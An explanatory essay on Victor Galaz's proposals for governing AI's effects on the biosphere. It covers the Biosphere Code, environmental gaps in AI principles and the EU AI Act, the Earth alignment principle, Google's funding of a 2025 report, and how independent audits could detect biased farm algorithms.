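# Victor Galaz's proposals for governing AI in sustainability and the biosphere

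## The Anthropocene gap and Galaz's path to AI

Victor Galaz is an associate professor in political science at Stockholm University's Stockholm Resilience Centre. Galaz also directs a programme on governance, technology and complexity at the Beijer Institute of Ecological Economics, which belongs to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's profile, Galaz studies the politics of rapid global change, including risks that spread through networks, the links between finance and the environment, and the effects of new technologies.

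Since 2015, Galaz and his co-authors have proposed rules for AI and other algorithms that affect farms, forests, oceans and the climate. The proposals rest on his earlier argument about why governments and other institutions handle planetary problems badly, which he developed in work on pandemics, finance and climate engineering.

### The planet as a political problem

The biosphere is the thin layer of life on Earth, including the ecosystems on which people depend. The Anthropocene is the present period, in which human activity is a main force changing the whole planet. When Galaz built a book around the word in 2014, geologists were still debating whether to make it an official epoch. A working group proposed that it began in 1952, with radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests as the marker. On 4 March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal, with 12 of its 18 members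 voting no, according to *The Anthropocene is not an epoch*, in The Conversation. One difficulty was that such changes did not begin at a single place or time.

The International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) approved the vote against an Anthropocene epoch two weeks later, but added that the word would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". Members of the working group had contested the vote, alleging procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments, according to the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. Little in Galaz's argument depends on who was right, because it concerns human impact on the planet, which the union affirmed, and the institutions meant to contain it.

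Planetary boundaries are an attempt to quantify that pressure by estimating the limits within which the Earth system stays stable. Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed them in 2009, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Galaz works, has updated them since. Researchers choose a process that helps to regulate the planet, pick a measurable indicator for it, and compare today's value with the Holocene, the period of stable climate in which civilisations grew. For example, a recent proposal would add a tenth boundary for the frozen parts of the Earth. According to Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026), the scientists behind it used a climate model to estimate the Holocene range of sea ice and set the limit at the low end, 19.8 million square kilometres. The figure for 2024 was 16.5 million.

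In September 2026 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported in its *Planetary Health Check* (2026) that seven of the nine established planetary boundaries had been breached: climate change, biosphere integrity, land use, fresh water, nitrogen and phosphorus flows, ocean acidification, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals. The ozone layer and levels of fine particles in the air remain within safe limits. All of these limits are uncertain, and each yearly edition applies its own definitions. A reading can therefore change because of revisions to the science rather than changes in the planet, as Globaia warns.

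### What the 2014 book argues

In *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics*, Galaz (2014) gave the name "Anthropocene gap" to society's failure to address the most profound environmental challenges of the period. In the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Will technology save the day?*, when the book came out, he described its subject as the challenges that environmental change and emerging technologies pose to "our political and institutional system".

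Institutions can fall behind the environmental changes they are meant to manage. An agency that manages a fishery can tighten quotas as the catch declines, which works as long as the decline is gradual. But many ecosystems absorb pressure for years and then go through a regime shift, an abrupt and sometimes irreversible change from one state to another, which may come without warning. An agency that waits for visible damage will then act too late. The cause of the damage may also lie in a commodity market on another continent, where the agency has no authority. Some of these forces also move faster than politics, since a trading program reacts in a fraction of a second while a treaty can take a decade.

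Parts of this were familiar by 2014. Rakhyun Kim, of Griffith University Law School in Brisbane, reviewed *Global Environmental Governance, Technology and Politics* the following year, and the works cited in the review help show which earlier research the book builds on (Kim, 2015). Besides the scientific literature on the Anthropocene, they include research on institutional "fit", the match between an ecosystem and the rules that govern it. Galaz had co-written a chapter on fit in 2008. Kim also cites Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom came to favour polycentric governance for climate change, in which many public and private bodies make decisions instead of one authority. Galaz added technology to this research, as something that can widen the gap or help to close it. He uses four cases to support this argument.

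Planetary boundaries set the scale of the problem, and Galaz does not think technology alone could bring humanity back inside them. In an endorsement on the publisher's page for the book, Mike Childs of Friends of the Earth notes that Galaz takes issue with the writer Mark Lynas over a "technology will solve all" approach. But Galaz does not oppose technology, and infectious disease shows why. Aircraft and trade routes can carry a new virus between continents within days, but digital networks can also pick up the early signs of an outbreak. Galaz has studied such warning systems.

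Geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, is both a remedy and a risk. Galaz (2012), in *Geo-engineering, Governance, and Social-Ecological Systems*, observed that ideas once dismissed as science fiction were moving towards the centre of climate politics. Galaz argued that geoengineering and care for the Earth could complement each other, and did not want an outright ban. Galaz wrote that geoengineering lacked an institutional setting strong enough to weed out proposals with considerable ecological risk, yet open to "novelty, fail-safe experimentation, and continuous learning".

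The 2014 book repeats the same formula, now as a requirement for environmental institutions in general. The requirement is hard to meet because rules strict enough to stop a dangerous experiment may also stop a useful one, and small trials of a climate intervention may not show how it would behave at full scale.

Galaz called the chapter on finance "Financial Markets, Robots and Ecosystems". The robots are trading programs, and his discussion of them is the part of the book that leads most directly to AI.

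These four hard problems illustrate the gap, but they cannot show how often institutions do keep up. The ozone layer is a counterexample. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and ozone is now one of the two boundaries still within safe limits. But the negotiators had a fairly short list of chemicals to deal with, and industry could develop substitutes. Pandemics and financial markets cannot be managed that way. The Anthropocene gap is therefore most defensible as a modest claim that institutions tend to fail where change is fast, nonlinear and connected all at once, and that success elsewhere is a poor guide to those cases.

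### From trading programs to AI

According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Banking for ecologists* (2015), banks and investors influence what happens to forests and oceans, often through complicated causal pathways that include algorithmic trading. The centre described the changes in financial markets as important but poorly understood. At that stage, Galaz and colleagues had a case for studying the link between algorithmic trading and ecosystems, but no estimate of the damage.

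Two years later Galaz and the political scientist Jon Pierre argued that markets become "hyperfunctional" when high speed and dense connections combine. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Superconnected, complex and ultrafast* (2017) summarises their argument. They took the term from medicine, where it describes an organ that does too much of its job. An overactive hypothalamus (a gland-like region of the brain), for example, causes trouble mainly for other organs. Similarly, algorithms that outpace every human decision-maker can work exactly as designed and still undermine trust in the financial system around them. The idea matters for what came later because it locates the danger in the surrounding system, so checking that each program does what its owner wants would not remove it.

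By then Galaz's interests already extended beyond finance. In *Dark Machines*, an interview for the podcast Cities 1.5, he dated his interest in AI to about ten years earlier, when people spoke more of algorithms, meaning the code that steers machines and decides what users see on social media. During that period, in 2015, he co-wrote The Biosphere Code, a manifesto on algorithms in the environment.

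Galaz turned to AI itself after two workshops in 2019, at Princeton University and in New York. The workshops led to *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability* (Galaz, Centeno et al., 2021), which he wrote with fourteen co-authors, including ecologists, engineers and specialists in catastrophic risk. The paper examines what could go wrong as machine learning, often built into sensors, drones and tractors, spreads through farming, forestry and the extraction of marine resources. Galaz and his colleagues searched a database of companies and investors and found 1,114 firms developing such products. Farming was the most prominent sector, and China and the United States stood out for investment.

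Their subject is systemic risk, which arises from interactions in a connected system and can spread through it. One tractor steering itself into a ditch is an accident, but if every farm in a region runs the same software, bad advice that reaches them all on the same day could be a systemic failure.

The group named four risks of this kind:

- Biased algorithms, trained on poor data or used in places they do not suit, can give damaging advice and withhold resources from the people whom the data represent least.
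- Unequal access can leave small farmers behind, since the gains from automation seem to be greatest for large farms that can spread the fixed costs over many acres.
- Cascading failures can begin with an internal fault or a cyberattack and travel along the links between machines, ecosystems and supply chains.
- Efficiency can come at the cost of resilience, the capacity of an ecosystem or society to absorb shocks and keep functioning, when managers optimise a landscape for a few products and lose the diversity that protects it.

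The evidence for these four is uneven, as the group acknowledged. It called the list a starting point and attached research questions to each item. For unequal access, it could cite early studies of who profits from digital farming. For bias, it relied on findings from policing and health care, and reasoned that similar errors "may very well emerge" in environmental uses. On resilience, Galaz and colleagues cited ample evidence that industrial farming simplifies landscapes, but conceded that AI's contribution would be hard to isolate because many other forces also change how people use land.

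They also deliberately left out AI's energy use and carbon footprint, which they regarded as known, direct effects, and the ways AI might help against climate change. They wanted the paper to complement the existing literature on both subjects, so its four risks are not a full account of AI's environmental effects, good or bad.

Galaz's later work addresses AI's energy use, which the earlier work had left out. In an interview for Cities 1.5, Galaz said that emissions from digital technology had stayed roughly flat for a long time, even as the world processed more information, but that the race to build ever larger generative models had ended this. AI's energy and water use is also part of the case in Galaz's most recent book, *Dark Machines* (Routledge, 2025). Galaz argues there that it is "naïve and dangerous" to assume that the climate crisis and technological change will converge to the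 benefit of people and the planet.

Galaz accepts that AI will both help and harm. But he considers it evasive to answer, as many people would, that the outcome depends on how AI is used, because this leaves out who decides on the uses. A small number of large technology companies, mostly in rich countries, steer AI development and invest where they expect to grow. Galaz predicts that this will lead to some useful local applications, such as better wildlife monitoring or smoother city traffic. On a much larger scale, he expects oil and gas companies to use AI to extract more fuel at a higher profit, the AI industry to use more energy and water, and false claims about the climate to become cheaper to produce.

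The book uses digital farming as a small worked example. Its stated goal is to feed more people with fewer resources. The technology is most profitable on very large farms with a single crop, so it will likely lead to more such farms and fewer family ones, even if nobody involved intended this. Galaz notes that some developers instead build AI tools with local farmers on open data, but sees a problem in how small these projects are compared with the mergers between agricultural and technology companies.

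The mechanism in this argument is plausible and does not require anyone to act in bad faith. The comparison of scale is weaker, because Galaz contrasts many small benefits with a few large harms without adding up either side. In the same interview, Galaz admitted that it was a little too early to judge the effects on jobs and inequality, and said that generative AI had not yet had a big impact on public opinion, though the risk was growing.

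The book's broad scope causes a further problem. Galaz uses "dark machines" for combinations of digital systems that are hard to see into because neural networks are opaque, companies keep secrets, or designers build interfaces that nudge users against their own interests. The term covers cryptocurrencies, which Galaz readily acknowledges are not AI. Pargman (2025), writing in *Sustainability and AI* after moderating a public conversation with Galaz at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, welcomed a book that starts from the state of the planet instead of the promise of the technology. But Pargman found its definition of AI "broad and fuzzy" and would have called the subject "computing (including AI)". The objection matters in practice because a cryptocurrency's electricity use is no evidence about a model that maps flood risk, and a rule that suits one may be useless for the other.

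The thesis allows for a better outcome, since incentives can change. Galaz said in the Beijer Institute's *New book* (2025) that technical fixes such as more efficient models can help, but that steering AI towards sustainability will ultimately require "moving from self-regulation to legal and economic measures" that make the industry measure and cut its footprint.

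## Putting the biosphere into AI principles and law

Galaz's first proposal for algorithms, in 2015, was a voluntary code. He and various co-authors then studied why most AI principles left out the environment, and the European Union adopted an AI law that does little to change this. By 2025, Galaz and various co-authors were asking governments for mandatory reporting, impact assessments and water standards.

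### The Biosphere Code

The Biosphere Code is a manifesto of seven principles for people who develop, use or regulate algorithms. It came out of an event in Stockholm on 4 October 2015, after about six months of preparation. Its model was the Oxford Principles of 2009, a short set of rules for geoengineering that includes public participation and governance before deployment. According to Vice's *We Need to Control Our Algorithms Before They Destroy the Environment*, Galaz thought the Oxford Principles showed how a few written values could start a wider debate. He hoped the Code would do something similar. Algorithms were not up for discussion at that year's UN climate talks, and Galaz said the main issue was to "put them on the agenda".

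Next Nature, a Dutch network that took part, published the full text with a list of twelve contributors. Four of them, including Galaz, worked at the Stockholm Resilience Centre. The others included Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford and people from a business school, a school for game developers and an investment cooperative.

Under the first principle, everyone involved with an algorithm, from the programmer to the policymaker, should take explicit responsibility for its effects on the biosphere. "Those responsible" should take remedial action if they predict large-scale damage to ecosystems or biodiversity, or if such damage becomes clear over time. The duty covers damage discovered later because some effects are indirect and appear only after many years.

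The Code's phrase "those responsible" can cover several parties. Galaz told Vice that some algorithms help decide where people fish and others assess the stock. If a fishery that relied on both collapsed, the programmer, the fleet owner and the agency behind the assessment would all be responsible under the Code, and each could blame the other two. The Code also does not assign anyone to judge whether damage has occurred or whether the remedy is enough.

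The second principle is that algorithms should serve humanity and the biosphere at large. The contributors wanted "ecologically responsible innovation", which improves human life without degrading the ecosystems that support it, and preferably strengthens them. Their examples were environmental monitoring and the re-greening of cities, and they warned against wasting resources on solving unimportant problems for the benefit of a few. This principle concerns which algorithms people should build, so a company could not satisfy it just by making an existing product more efficient.

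The third principle, fair distribution, covers environmental risks such as chemical hazards and the loss of clean water. The contributors were thinking partly of finance, where many firms that share an algorithm can all move in the same direction and create risks for people who never profited from it. Galaz told Vice that bad data from financial algorithms could make prices crash, and farmers in developing economies might then have to force more crops out of their soil. The contributors therefore wanted people to consider the probability of ruin as well as the expected gain, since a gamble with good average odds can still be unfair if other people bear the worst outcome.

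Three further principles are that people should be able to reprogram algorithms when something goes wrong, that algorithms should help society cope with surprises, and that they should be based on open code and validated data. The last principle is that algorithms should be "inspiring, playful and beautiful".

### The dispute over the Code

Sandberg defended the Code that same month in an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, *Don’t write evil algorithms*. He thought the Code was a first step towards something useful, though he asked whether it was just another plea for everyone to be moral and rational. Ethics codes for software engineers already existed, he argued, but many people outside engineering also create algorithms. He thought societies could reward constructive uses of algorithms and discourage destructive ones, provided that someone first studied what algorithms do, and that it would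 be a gain if even one programmer chose a better algorithm.

One commenter criticised the Code, writing that business and banking "could sign up to most of it" and everything would stay much the same. The commenter said that an elite had written the Code without input from the poor or persecuted minorities, and had presented its own liberalism as neutral. The commenter wanted tougher rules, including a right for anyone to veto an algorithm that affected them, but conceded that such rules would bankrupt Google and might cause a global economic collapse.

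Sandberg answered the earlier comments in the thread, but not the final one, which contained the points about business and the elite. He responded to the charge of liberal bias by saying that he was probably the most right-wing person at the meeting, and that people of most ideologies are too optimistic about predicting what an algorithm will do. He wrote that a veto right would let people block long division or alphabetical sorting, and the commenter countered that alphabetical sorting is known to discriminate. Sandberg accepted that far better principles were possible, but thought they would take "a very broad discussion", and that starting from one political view would not win everyone's support.

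Both unanswered objections have some merit. The Code is largely about land and sea, but its listed contributors include no farming, fishing or forestry organisation. It also does not require companies that sign it to measure, publish or stop anything. The contributors offered it as "food for thought and debate", which did not require it to be binding, but getting companies to change their behaviour would require something stronger.

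### Counting the environment in AI principles

Over the next few years, companies, governments and international organisations published many principles for "responsible" or "ethical" AI. In their 2021 paper on systemic risks, Galaz and colleagues checked whether these principles mentioned the biosphere. They searched 186 public documents for keywords on core ethical concerns and on sustainability, and found that the ethical terms were clearly more common.

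The keyword count, which the group called a "rough and imperfect metric", does not distinguish firm commitments from passing mentions. The group also pointed out that a document may help ecosystems indirectly without mentioning them. For example, a principle of transparency could push companies to build forestry systems that people can understand and that adapt to a changing climate. This would reduce transfer context bias, the error that arises when a model built for one setting is used in another. There were exceptions to the pattern. An expert group advising the EU, for instance, had recommended that AI systems be sustainable and benefit future generations.

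Newer counts using different methods have found similar results. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) examined guidance from the IEEE, an engineering association, and found 34 mentions of environmental sustainability, the fewest for any of seven principles, compared with 95 for human well-being. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks* (2026) found that very few of the practical tools in a catalogue kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, address AI's energy use or carbon footprint. This lack of tools may matter more than how rarely guidance mentions the environment, since developers who want to follow a principle need some way to do it.

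Galaz and colleagues suggested that this neglect arises because environmental harm usually falls on other people and is hard to quantify, so developers have little incentive to follow a principle that costs them money. Technical standards for trustworthy AI had not corrected this, as they dealt mainly with known social problems such as poor transparency. The group wanted standards for smart farming and agricultural machinery to address these problems along with the wider risks to ecosystems and supply chains.

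Draft laws had a similar weakness, because they mostly protected individuals, such as consumers who buy unsafe products. A program that recommends fertiliser could be safe for every farmer who uses it, but the fertiliser they apply across a whole region could still pollute a lake. The EU's draft AI Act mentioned climate change only in passing and left environmental sustainability voluntary. The group did not expect environmental law to make up for this, because governments had protected ecosystems so poorly until then.

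### What the EU's AI Act requires

The final Act entered into force in August 2024, and much of this criticism still applies. Its preamble states that people should develop and use AI in an environmentally friendly way, but as the Green Software Foundation explains, the preamble only guides interpretation. The most concrete duty is for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption.

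The EU AI Act places many obligations on providers of high-risk systems, but does not require them to monitor their environmental impact, according to *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025). Article 95 encourages them to assess and reduce it voluntarily, and Article 112 allows for stricter requirements when the EU revises the Act. The EU has also requested technical standards on saving energy and other resources. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the standards bodies have not yet delivered them, so the detailed documentation rules remain undefined.

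The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to change deadlines and clarify supervisors' powers, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The key changes listed by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) include a ban on explicit deepfakes and wider exemptions for smaller companies, but none is environmental. Separately, the European Commission asked AI developers that spring how to measure energy use, partly to help design a possible AI energy label, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026).

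Better energy figures would still miss the harm caused by AI's applications, which is a large part of the problem. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, found that the Act fails to address indirect emissions from these applications, such as those from an oil company using AI to extract more fuel. The analysis proposes interpreting the Act's mandatory risk assessment to include environmental concerns, which would not require a new law. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) calls the harm from ordinary AI applications a blind spot, because the debate focuses on AI's own footprint and on finding green uses for it.

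Separate EU rules require data centres to report their energy use, water consumption and use of renewables, according to Revolve's *Energy Costs Remain Out of Sight in the AI Act*. The Observatory on the Environmental Footprint of AI's *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive* recommends adding indicators beyond energy and covering computing done outside the EU. It also argues that further regulation will need objectives. Reporting alone does not stop a company's consumption from rising.

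### Earth alignment

In *Nature Sustainability*, Gaffney, Luers and colleagues (2025) proposed a principle of "Earth alignment" that would also cover indirect harms. It states that people should develop and use AI in ways that promote planetary stability. The name extends to the planet the term "alignment", which AI researchers use for making AI systems reliably pursue goals that benefit people. Galaz, one of eleven authors, helped revise the article, which four of the others conceived and wrote.

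A strongly aligned AI system would meet three criteria over its whole life cycle:

- It helps to speed up the shift to sustainable production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least does not obstruct it.
- It supports fair access to AI tools for sustainability and avoids concentrations of power.
- It strengthens social cohesion and trust, and gives people reliable information.

Gaffney and colleagues include power and trust in an environmental principle because protecting the planet takes collective action, which is harder in unequal or distrustful societies. Alignment is also a matter of degree, and efficiency alone does not establish it. Under the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and total resource use can rise. Driverless cars, for example, could make transport more efficient but add to congestion through empty trips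 and longer commutes.

The article proposes that governments make environmental reporting mandatory for companies. The reports would cover business models and effects on society, including the risk of misinformation, as well as energy and water. Governments should also consider classifying AI applications as "high" or "unacceptable" risk if they could foreseeably threaten the stability of the Earth system. Companies should include Earth alignment in their own risk assessments, starting with whether a business model based on advertising is compatible with lower emissions. They should also cut the total footprint of their operations even as AI grows.

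Some of this is much easier to put into law than the rest. An auditor can check an electricity bill but has no comparable measure of a business model's effect on social cohesion. The risk classes are also hard to apply, because hardly any single application threatens the Earth system by itself, and the danger comes from many of them together. Regulators would almost never use the class if they assessed each application alone, but counting every contribution might bring in ordinary advertising software. The article does not say where the threshold should be.

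In *Governing the Twin Transition for a Planet-Compatible Future*, Larosa, a co-author of the article, calls for impact assessments in advance and argues that the principle needs international endorsement to be effective. Such endorsement will be hard to get. Gaffney and colleagues note that in January 2025 the US government revoked an executive order on AI that had included environmental considerations.

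### Duties for governments

The most specific demands appear in a November 2025 report on AI as a research method, by Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*. In its final chapter, Galaz and seven co-authors ask governments to establish and enforce ethical guidelines based on "FATES": fairness, accountability, transparency, ethics and sustainability. This adds sustainability to a fairly standard list, and by itself it would be open to the same objection as the Biosphere Code. But the chapter, which is also online as the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Conclusions and recommendations*, sets out firmer duties as well. Governments should:

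- mandate and enforce transparency
- make hardware producers responsible for more of their electronic waste
- set water-efficiency standards for cooling systems
- require companies to use only renewable energy
- require environmental impact assessments
- protect vulnerable communities from allocative harm, where a system withholds resources or opportunities from certain groups.

The report gives reasons for these duties. Discarded electronics can release lead, mercury and cadmium into soil and water, and the people who live near dumps often lack legal protection. Data centres use water on site for cooling, and the power plants that supply them use more. Analysts disagree about whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. Some find a net benefit if governments adopt supportive climate policies, while others expect growing demand to cancel out the gains.

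The details of such rules would matter. A cooling standard covers only the water used on site. Parra (2026), in *Google cambia agua por aire para enfriar centro de datos en Chile*, reported that Google was switching a data centre in Chile from water to air cooling but skipping the environmental impact assessment. Air cooling spares the local water supply but usually takes more electricity, a trade-off that an assessment should examine. The renewable energy rule would need to require new capacity, because if a company buys power from existing wind farms, other customers may use more power from fossil fuels instead.

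In his own statements, Galaz has been clear that voluntary action will not be enough. He called for legal and economic measures through the Beijer Institute, and said in the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* that AI's benefits will not materialise without more "transparency, oversight and regulation". The economic measures are less developed. Making producers responsible for waste would put a cost on it, but the 2025 report does not recommend a charge on AI's energy, water or carbon.

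### Google's part in the 2025 report

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, co-produced and partly funded the report. The project grew out of a workshop in Stockholm in January 2025. *Humanity needs to scale up the good AI solutions for our planet* (2025), published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, describes the workshop as part of a collaboration with the company. The report's abstract names DeepMind as a partner alongside the centre and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The centre's press release, *Responsible AI can help science tackle the planetary crises* (2025), says only the two research institutes produced the report, though it quotes a DeepMind contributor.

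Galaz and colleagues disclose their ties to industry in the report. DeepMind funded the workshop, travel, research assistance, design and layout. Two of the 29 authors, Drew Purves and Claudia van der Salm, work at DeepMind, and van der Salm worked with Galaz and others on the summary, conclusions and recommendations. Galaz receives funding from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and has consulted for the companies Klarna and Milkywire on a programme about AI and climate resilience. The Earth alignment article also has ties to industry. Amy Luers, one of its main writers, works for Microsoft, which co-organised the workshop that led to it.

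None of this shows that Google shaped the findings. Several of the recommendations would cost the company money, and *Dark Machines*, which Galaz published the same year, is highly critical of large technology companies. The Earth alignment article calls for absolute cuts in AI's footprint, even though one of its main writers was a Microsoft employee.

But the report's aim was to explore how AI could help sustainability research, which it concludes is an opportunity "the world cannot afford to miss". It is not an independent judgement on whether AI will do the planet more good than harm. A sponsor can influence a project through the choice of question without altering the answers. For example, the report's recommendations would make data centres cleaner but would not limit how many companies build. An independent team might also have left out such a limit, so the omission proves little, but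 it is a good reason to read the report alongside work that no AI company has funded.

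## Auditing algorithms and including the people they affect

Checking whether a program gives a farmer good advice requires examining the program itself, because company reports on energy and water use would not show this. The Biosphere Code already called for open code and validated data, and Galaz (2016), in *A manifesto for algorithms in the environment*, presented it as a response to environmental effects that need public scrutiny. In later texts, Galaz and various co-authors also propose independent audits and measures to include the regions and people that AI research tends to miss.

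### What there is to check

An algorithmic audit is a check of an algorithm's data, behaviour and effects against a stated standard, ideally by an independent party. For a program that tells farmers when to irrigate, an auditor would want to examine the training data (which farms, crops and years it covers), the code (including what the program is designed to maximise), the program in use (what it recommends and whether farmers follow it), and the effects on harvests, groundwater and incomes.

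The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, distinguishes three kinds of algorithm audit. Code audits examine the code itself, process audits examine documentation and design decisions, and outcome audits compare how decisions affect different groups. Code audits are rare because few companies let outsiders see their code. Outcome audits depend less on the company's cooperation, since an outsider can compare the advice farmers receive with their harvests. In farming and forestry, outcome audits also have to cover effects on the land, where damage may appear years later or on a neighbour's property.

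### The dispute over automated wildness

One of Galaz's early arguments for transparency concerned nature reserves. Conservation often takes a lot of human work, such as reseeding or removing invasive species, which conflicts somewhat with the aim of leaving nature alone. In *Designing Autonomy* (2017), the landscape architect Bradley Cantrell, the historian Laura Martin and the ecologist Erle Ellis asked whether a deep-learning system could do this work without direct human intervention.

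They called their imagined system a "wildness creator". It would control sensors and machinery at a site and learn for itself how to strengthen nonhuman influences there and counter human ones. Yong wrote in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for The Atlantic, that it might block artificial light, redirect water or send out drones to cull invasive species. Nothing like it existed, though the paper described eight semi-autonomous projects, including a fleet of cheap robots for cleaning up toxic spills, according to Harvard's Graduate School of Design. The three did not recommend building a wildness creator, and Cantrell told Yong, "That's not the direction I want to see us going."

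Galaz and Mouazen (2017) pointed out in a letter to the same journal, *'New Wilderness' Requires Algorithmic Transparency*, that choosing a conservation goal involves value judgements. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's blog post *Designing Autonomy* recounts their point and compares the wildness creator with a driverless car, which has the clear goal of reaching an address and the clear constraint of not hitting anything. A nature reserve has no such obvious goal. Its managers could protect rare species, keep common ones abundant, maximise the benefits people get from the ecosystem or preserve a particular mix of species. If one species began to crowd out the rest, some of these goals would justify a cull and others would not, and people can only dispute the choice of goal if they know what it was.

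Ellis, Cantrell and Martin replied in the same issue with *Transparency and Control of Autonomous Wildness* (2017). The two sides seem to have held fairly similar values. Martin told Yong that decisions about which species may live in a landscape are social and political, though people present them as purely technical. Ellis was uneasy about robots that kill crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef, because the starfish is a native species with occasional population outbreaks.

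But Ellis also hoped that a learning system might find ways to protect nature that would never occur to a human. That is the idea's main appeal, but it is also the hardest part to reconcile with transparency, since people may struggle to check a strategy that none of them would have thought of. Eric Higgs, who studies ecology and philosophy at the University of Victoria, said that conservation works only when people are invested in caring for their land, and that the wildness creator "is a denial of that". Transparency cannot answer this objection, because local people could read all of the code and still have no part in looking after the land.

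### Three biases to look for

In their 2021 paper on systemic risks, Galaz and colleagues described three biases that could affect algorithms used on farms and in forests. Samuel Segun, Galaz and Maria Schewenius describe them again in a chapter of the 2025 report.

Training data bias comes from poor, limited or skewed data. Small farms in poor regions leave few digital records, so a program may learn little about them. Unless local farmers and experts check its advice, it could recommend the wrong treatment to people who already struggle to keep their yields high and stable. Before anyone uses the program, an auditor can look for this bias by counting how many farms of each kind the data include.

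Transfer context bias can arise even when the data are good, for example when a model of a large industrial farm fails on a small one. Simple models for monitoring forests and the carbon they absorb have already caused controversy, which the 2021 paper attributes partly to transfer context bias. The developer's test results would not reveal the problem if they all came from the original setting. An auditor needs measurements from the place where people use the model, and needs to repeat them because ecosystems change.

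Interpretation bias arises when a program works as designed but its user misunderstands it or expects something it cannot do. Many farmers, for example, have used precision technology to apply more nitrogen fertiliser instead of less, hoping for higher yields. Galaz and colleagues hold developers partly responsible, as they could not yet turn complex maps into suitable instructions for managing a crop.

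The fertiliser case is the best supported of these examples because it describes something farmers do, while the smallholder case is a warning about what could happen. But "bias" may be the wrong word for some of what farmers do. A farmer who spreads extra nitrogen may understand the program and care more about the harvest than the river. An auditor would have to talk to farmers to find out, because their reasons are not in the code. Clearer instructions would help a farmer who misunderstood the program, but one who put the harvest first might respond only to a limit on fertiliser or a higher price.

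### A worked example

This example is invented. A program recommends nitrogen fertiliser to 10,000 farms, of which 9,950 are large and 50 are smallholdings. On average, its advice misses the right dose by 10 kg per hectare on the large farms and by 40 kg on the smallholdings. If an auditor pools all the farms, the average error is:

(9,950 × 10 + 50 × 40) ÷ 10,000 = 10.15 kg per hectare

That is almost the same as the figure for large farms alone, so readers couldn't tell from it that the advice is four times worse for smallholders. Even if the smallholders' error doubled to 80 kg, the pooled figure would rise only to 10.35 kg. An audit therefore has to report the groups separately.

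A random sample of 200 farms would contain one smallholding on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none, so the auditor should deliberately include enough smallholdings to measure. The direction of the error also matters, because a dose 40 kg too low can reduce a family's harvest, while one 40 kg too high wastes money and can pollute a stream. Someone also has to choose which groups to compare, since a program that does equally well on large and small farms might still do badly on sandy soil.

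### Who audits, and with what power

In the 2025 report, Galaz and colleagues recommend ways for several groups to make AI more open and check how it works. They ask researchers to advocate open access to training data and source code, and to press for rigorous evaluation of AI models. They ask companies to test their systems rigorously, especially those for sustainability, and to build decision-support tools that users can understand. Public agencies should also promote open data and code, and philanthropies should support "independent auditing and oversight mechanisms" for AI in sustainability.

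The chapter oddly addresses its request for audits to philanthropies, which can pay for an audit but cannot make a company hand over its records. It also asks governments to enforce transparency, but does not link this to auditors. It does not say who would qualify as an auditor, how large an error would count as a failure, or what would happen to a product that failed. In 2021, Galaz and different co-authors had listed independent audits among proposals for regulating AI, alongside greater powers for regulators, so he knew of a legal route.

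The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung argues that meaningful audits need strong, enforceable rights to information. For the invented fertiliser program, an accredited auditor could have the right to see the advice given to each farm. Regulation could also set a maximum error for each group of farms and let a regulator stop sales to smallholders until the developer fixes the problem. Without a maximum error, the developer could publish the 40 kg figure and keep selling the program.

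### The limits of openness

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such programs secret. Galaz and colleagues recount in the 2021 paper that in November 2019 prosecutors charged a former employee of Monsanto, an agricultural company, with economic espionage over copies of its "Nutrient Optimizer". This predictive algorithm was a critical part of a platform that collects data from fields to raise productivity. A company is unlikely to publish code that valuable, but an auditor can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, much as financial auditors inspect accounts.

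Privacy is harder to protect. The 2021 paper warns that even sparse location data from phones and vehicles can help identify a person. Farm records carry a similar risk, because a lender or buyer could use them to learn how badly a farmer's season had gone. A fair audit must report small groups separately, which increases this risk. If a dataset covers only 50 smallholdings, removing the names might not hide the farmers' identities.

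Some models are also hard to explain even with full access. A common approach is to explain the output afterwards, for instance by stating that the recommended dose would have been lower if the soil had been wetter. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, criticise such explanations for simplifying the model and possibly misleading the public. They would rather developers disclose which goals an algorithm serves and measure how far it achieves them. This would partly address Galaz and Mouazen's concern about the wildness creator, because people could debate its goal without understanding every strategy it had learned.

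Galaz and colleagues encountered this problem on a small scale in their 2025 report. To survey research on AI and sustainability, they collected 21,648 articles. They screened the 1,670 most cited by hand and used Rayyan, a commercial AI tool, to screen the rest. Rayyan flagged 7,679 as likely to be relevant. These make up about 90% of the final 8,504 studies, yet the team could not inspect Rayyan's algorithms, training data or thresholds for including a study. They acknowledged that this could have skewed the selection of less-cited articles. They checked the titles of the selected studies for relevant keywords, but this check could not find relevant articles that Rayyan had wrongly rejected.

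The team did better with the language model it used to identify the AI methods in each study. It checked 100 randomly chosen articles by hand and found that the model had extracted the right keywords in 93% of cases and agreed with the human classification in 88%. This check did not require understanding how the model works internally. Outcome checks like this are often the most practical form of audit, provided that they also sample what the system left out.

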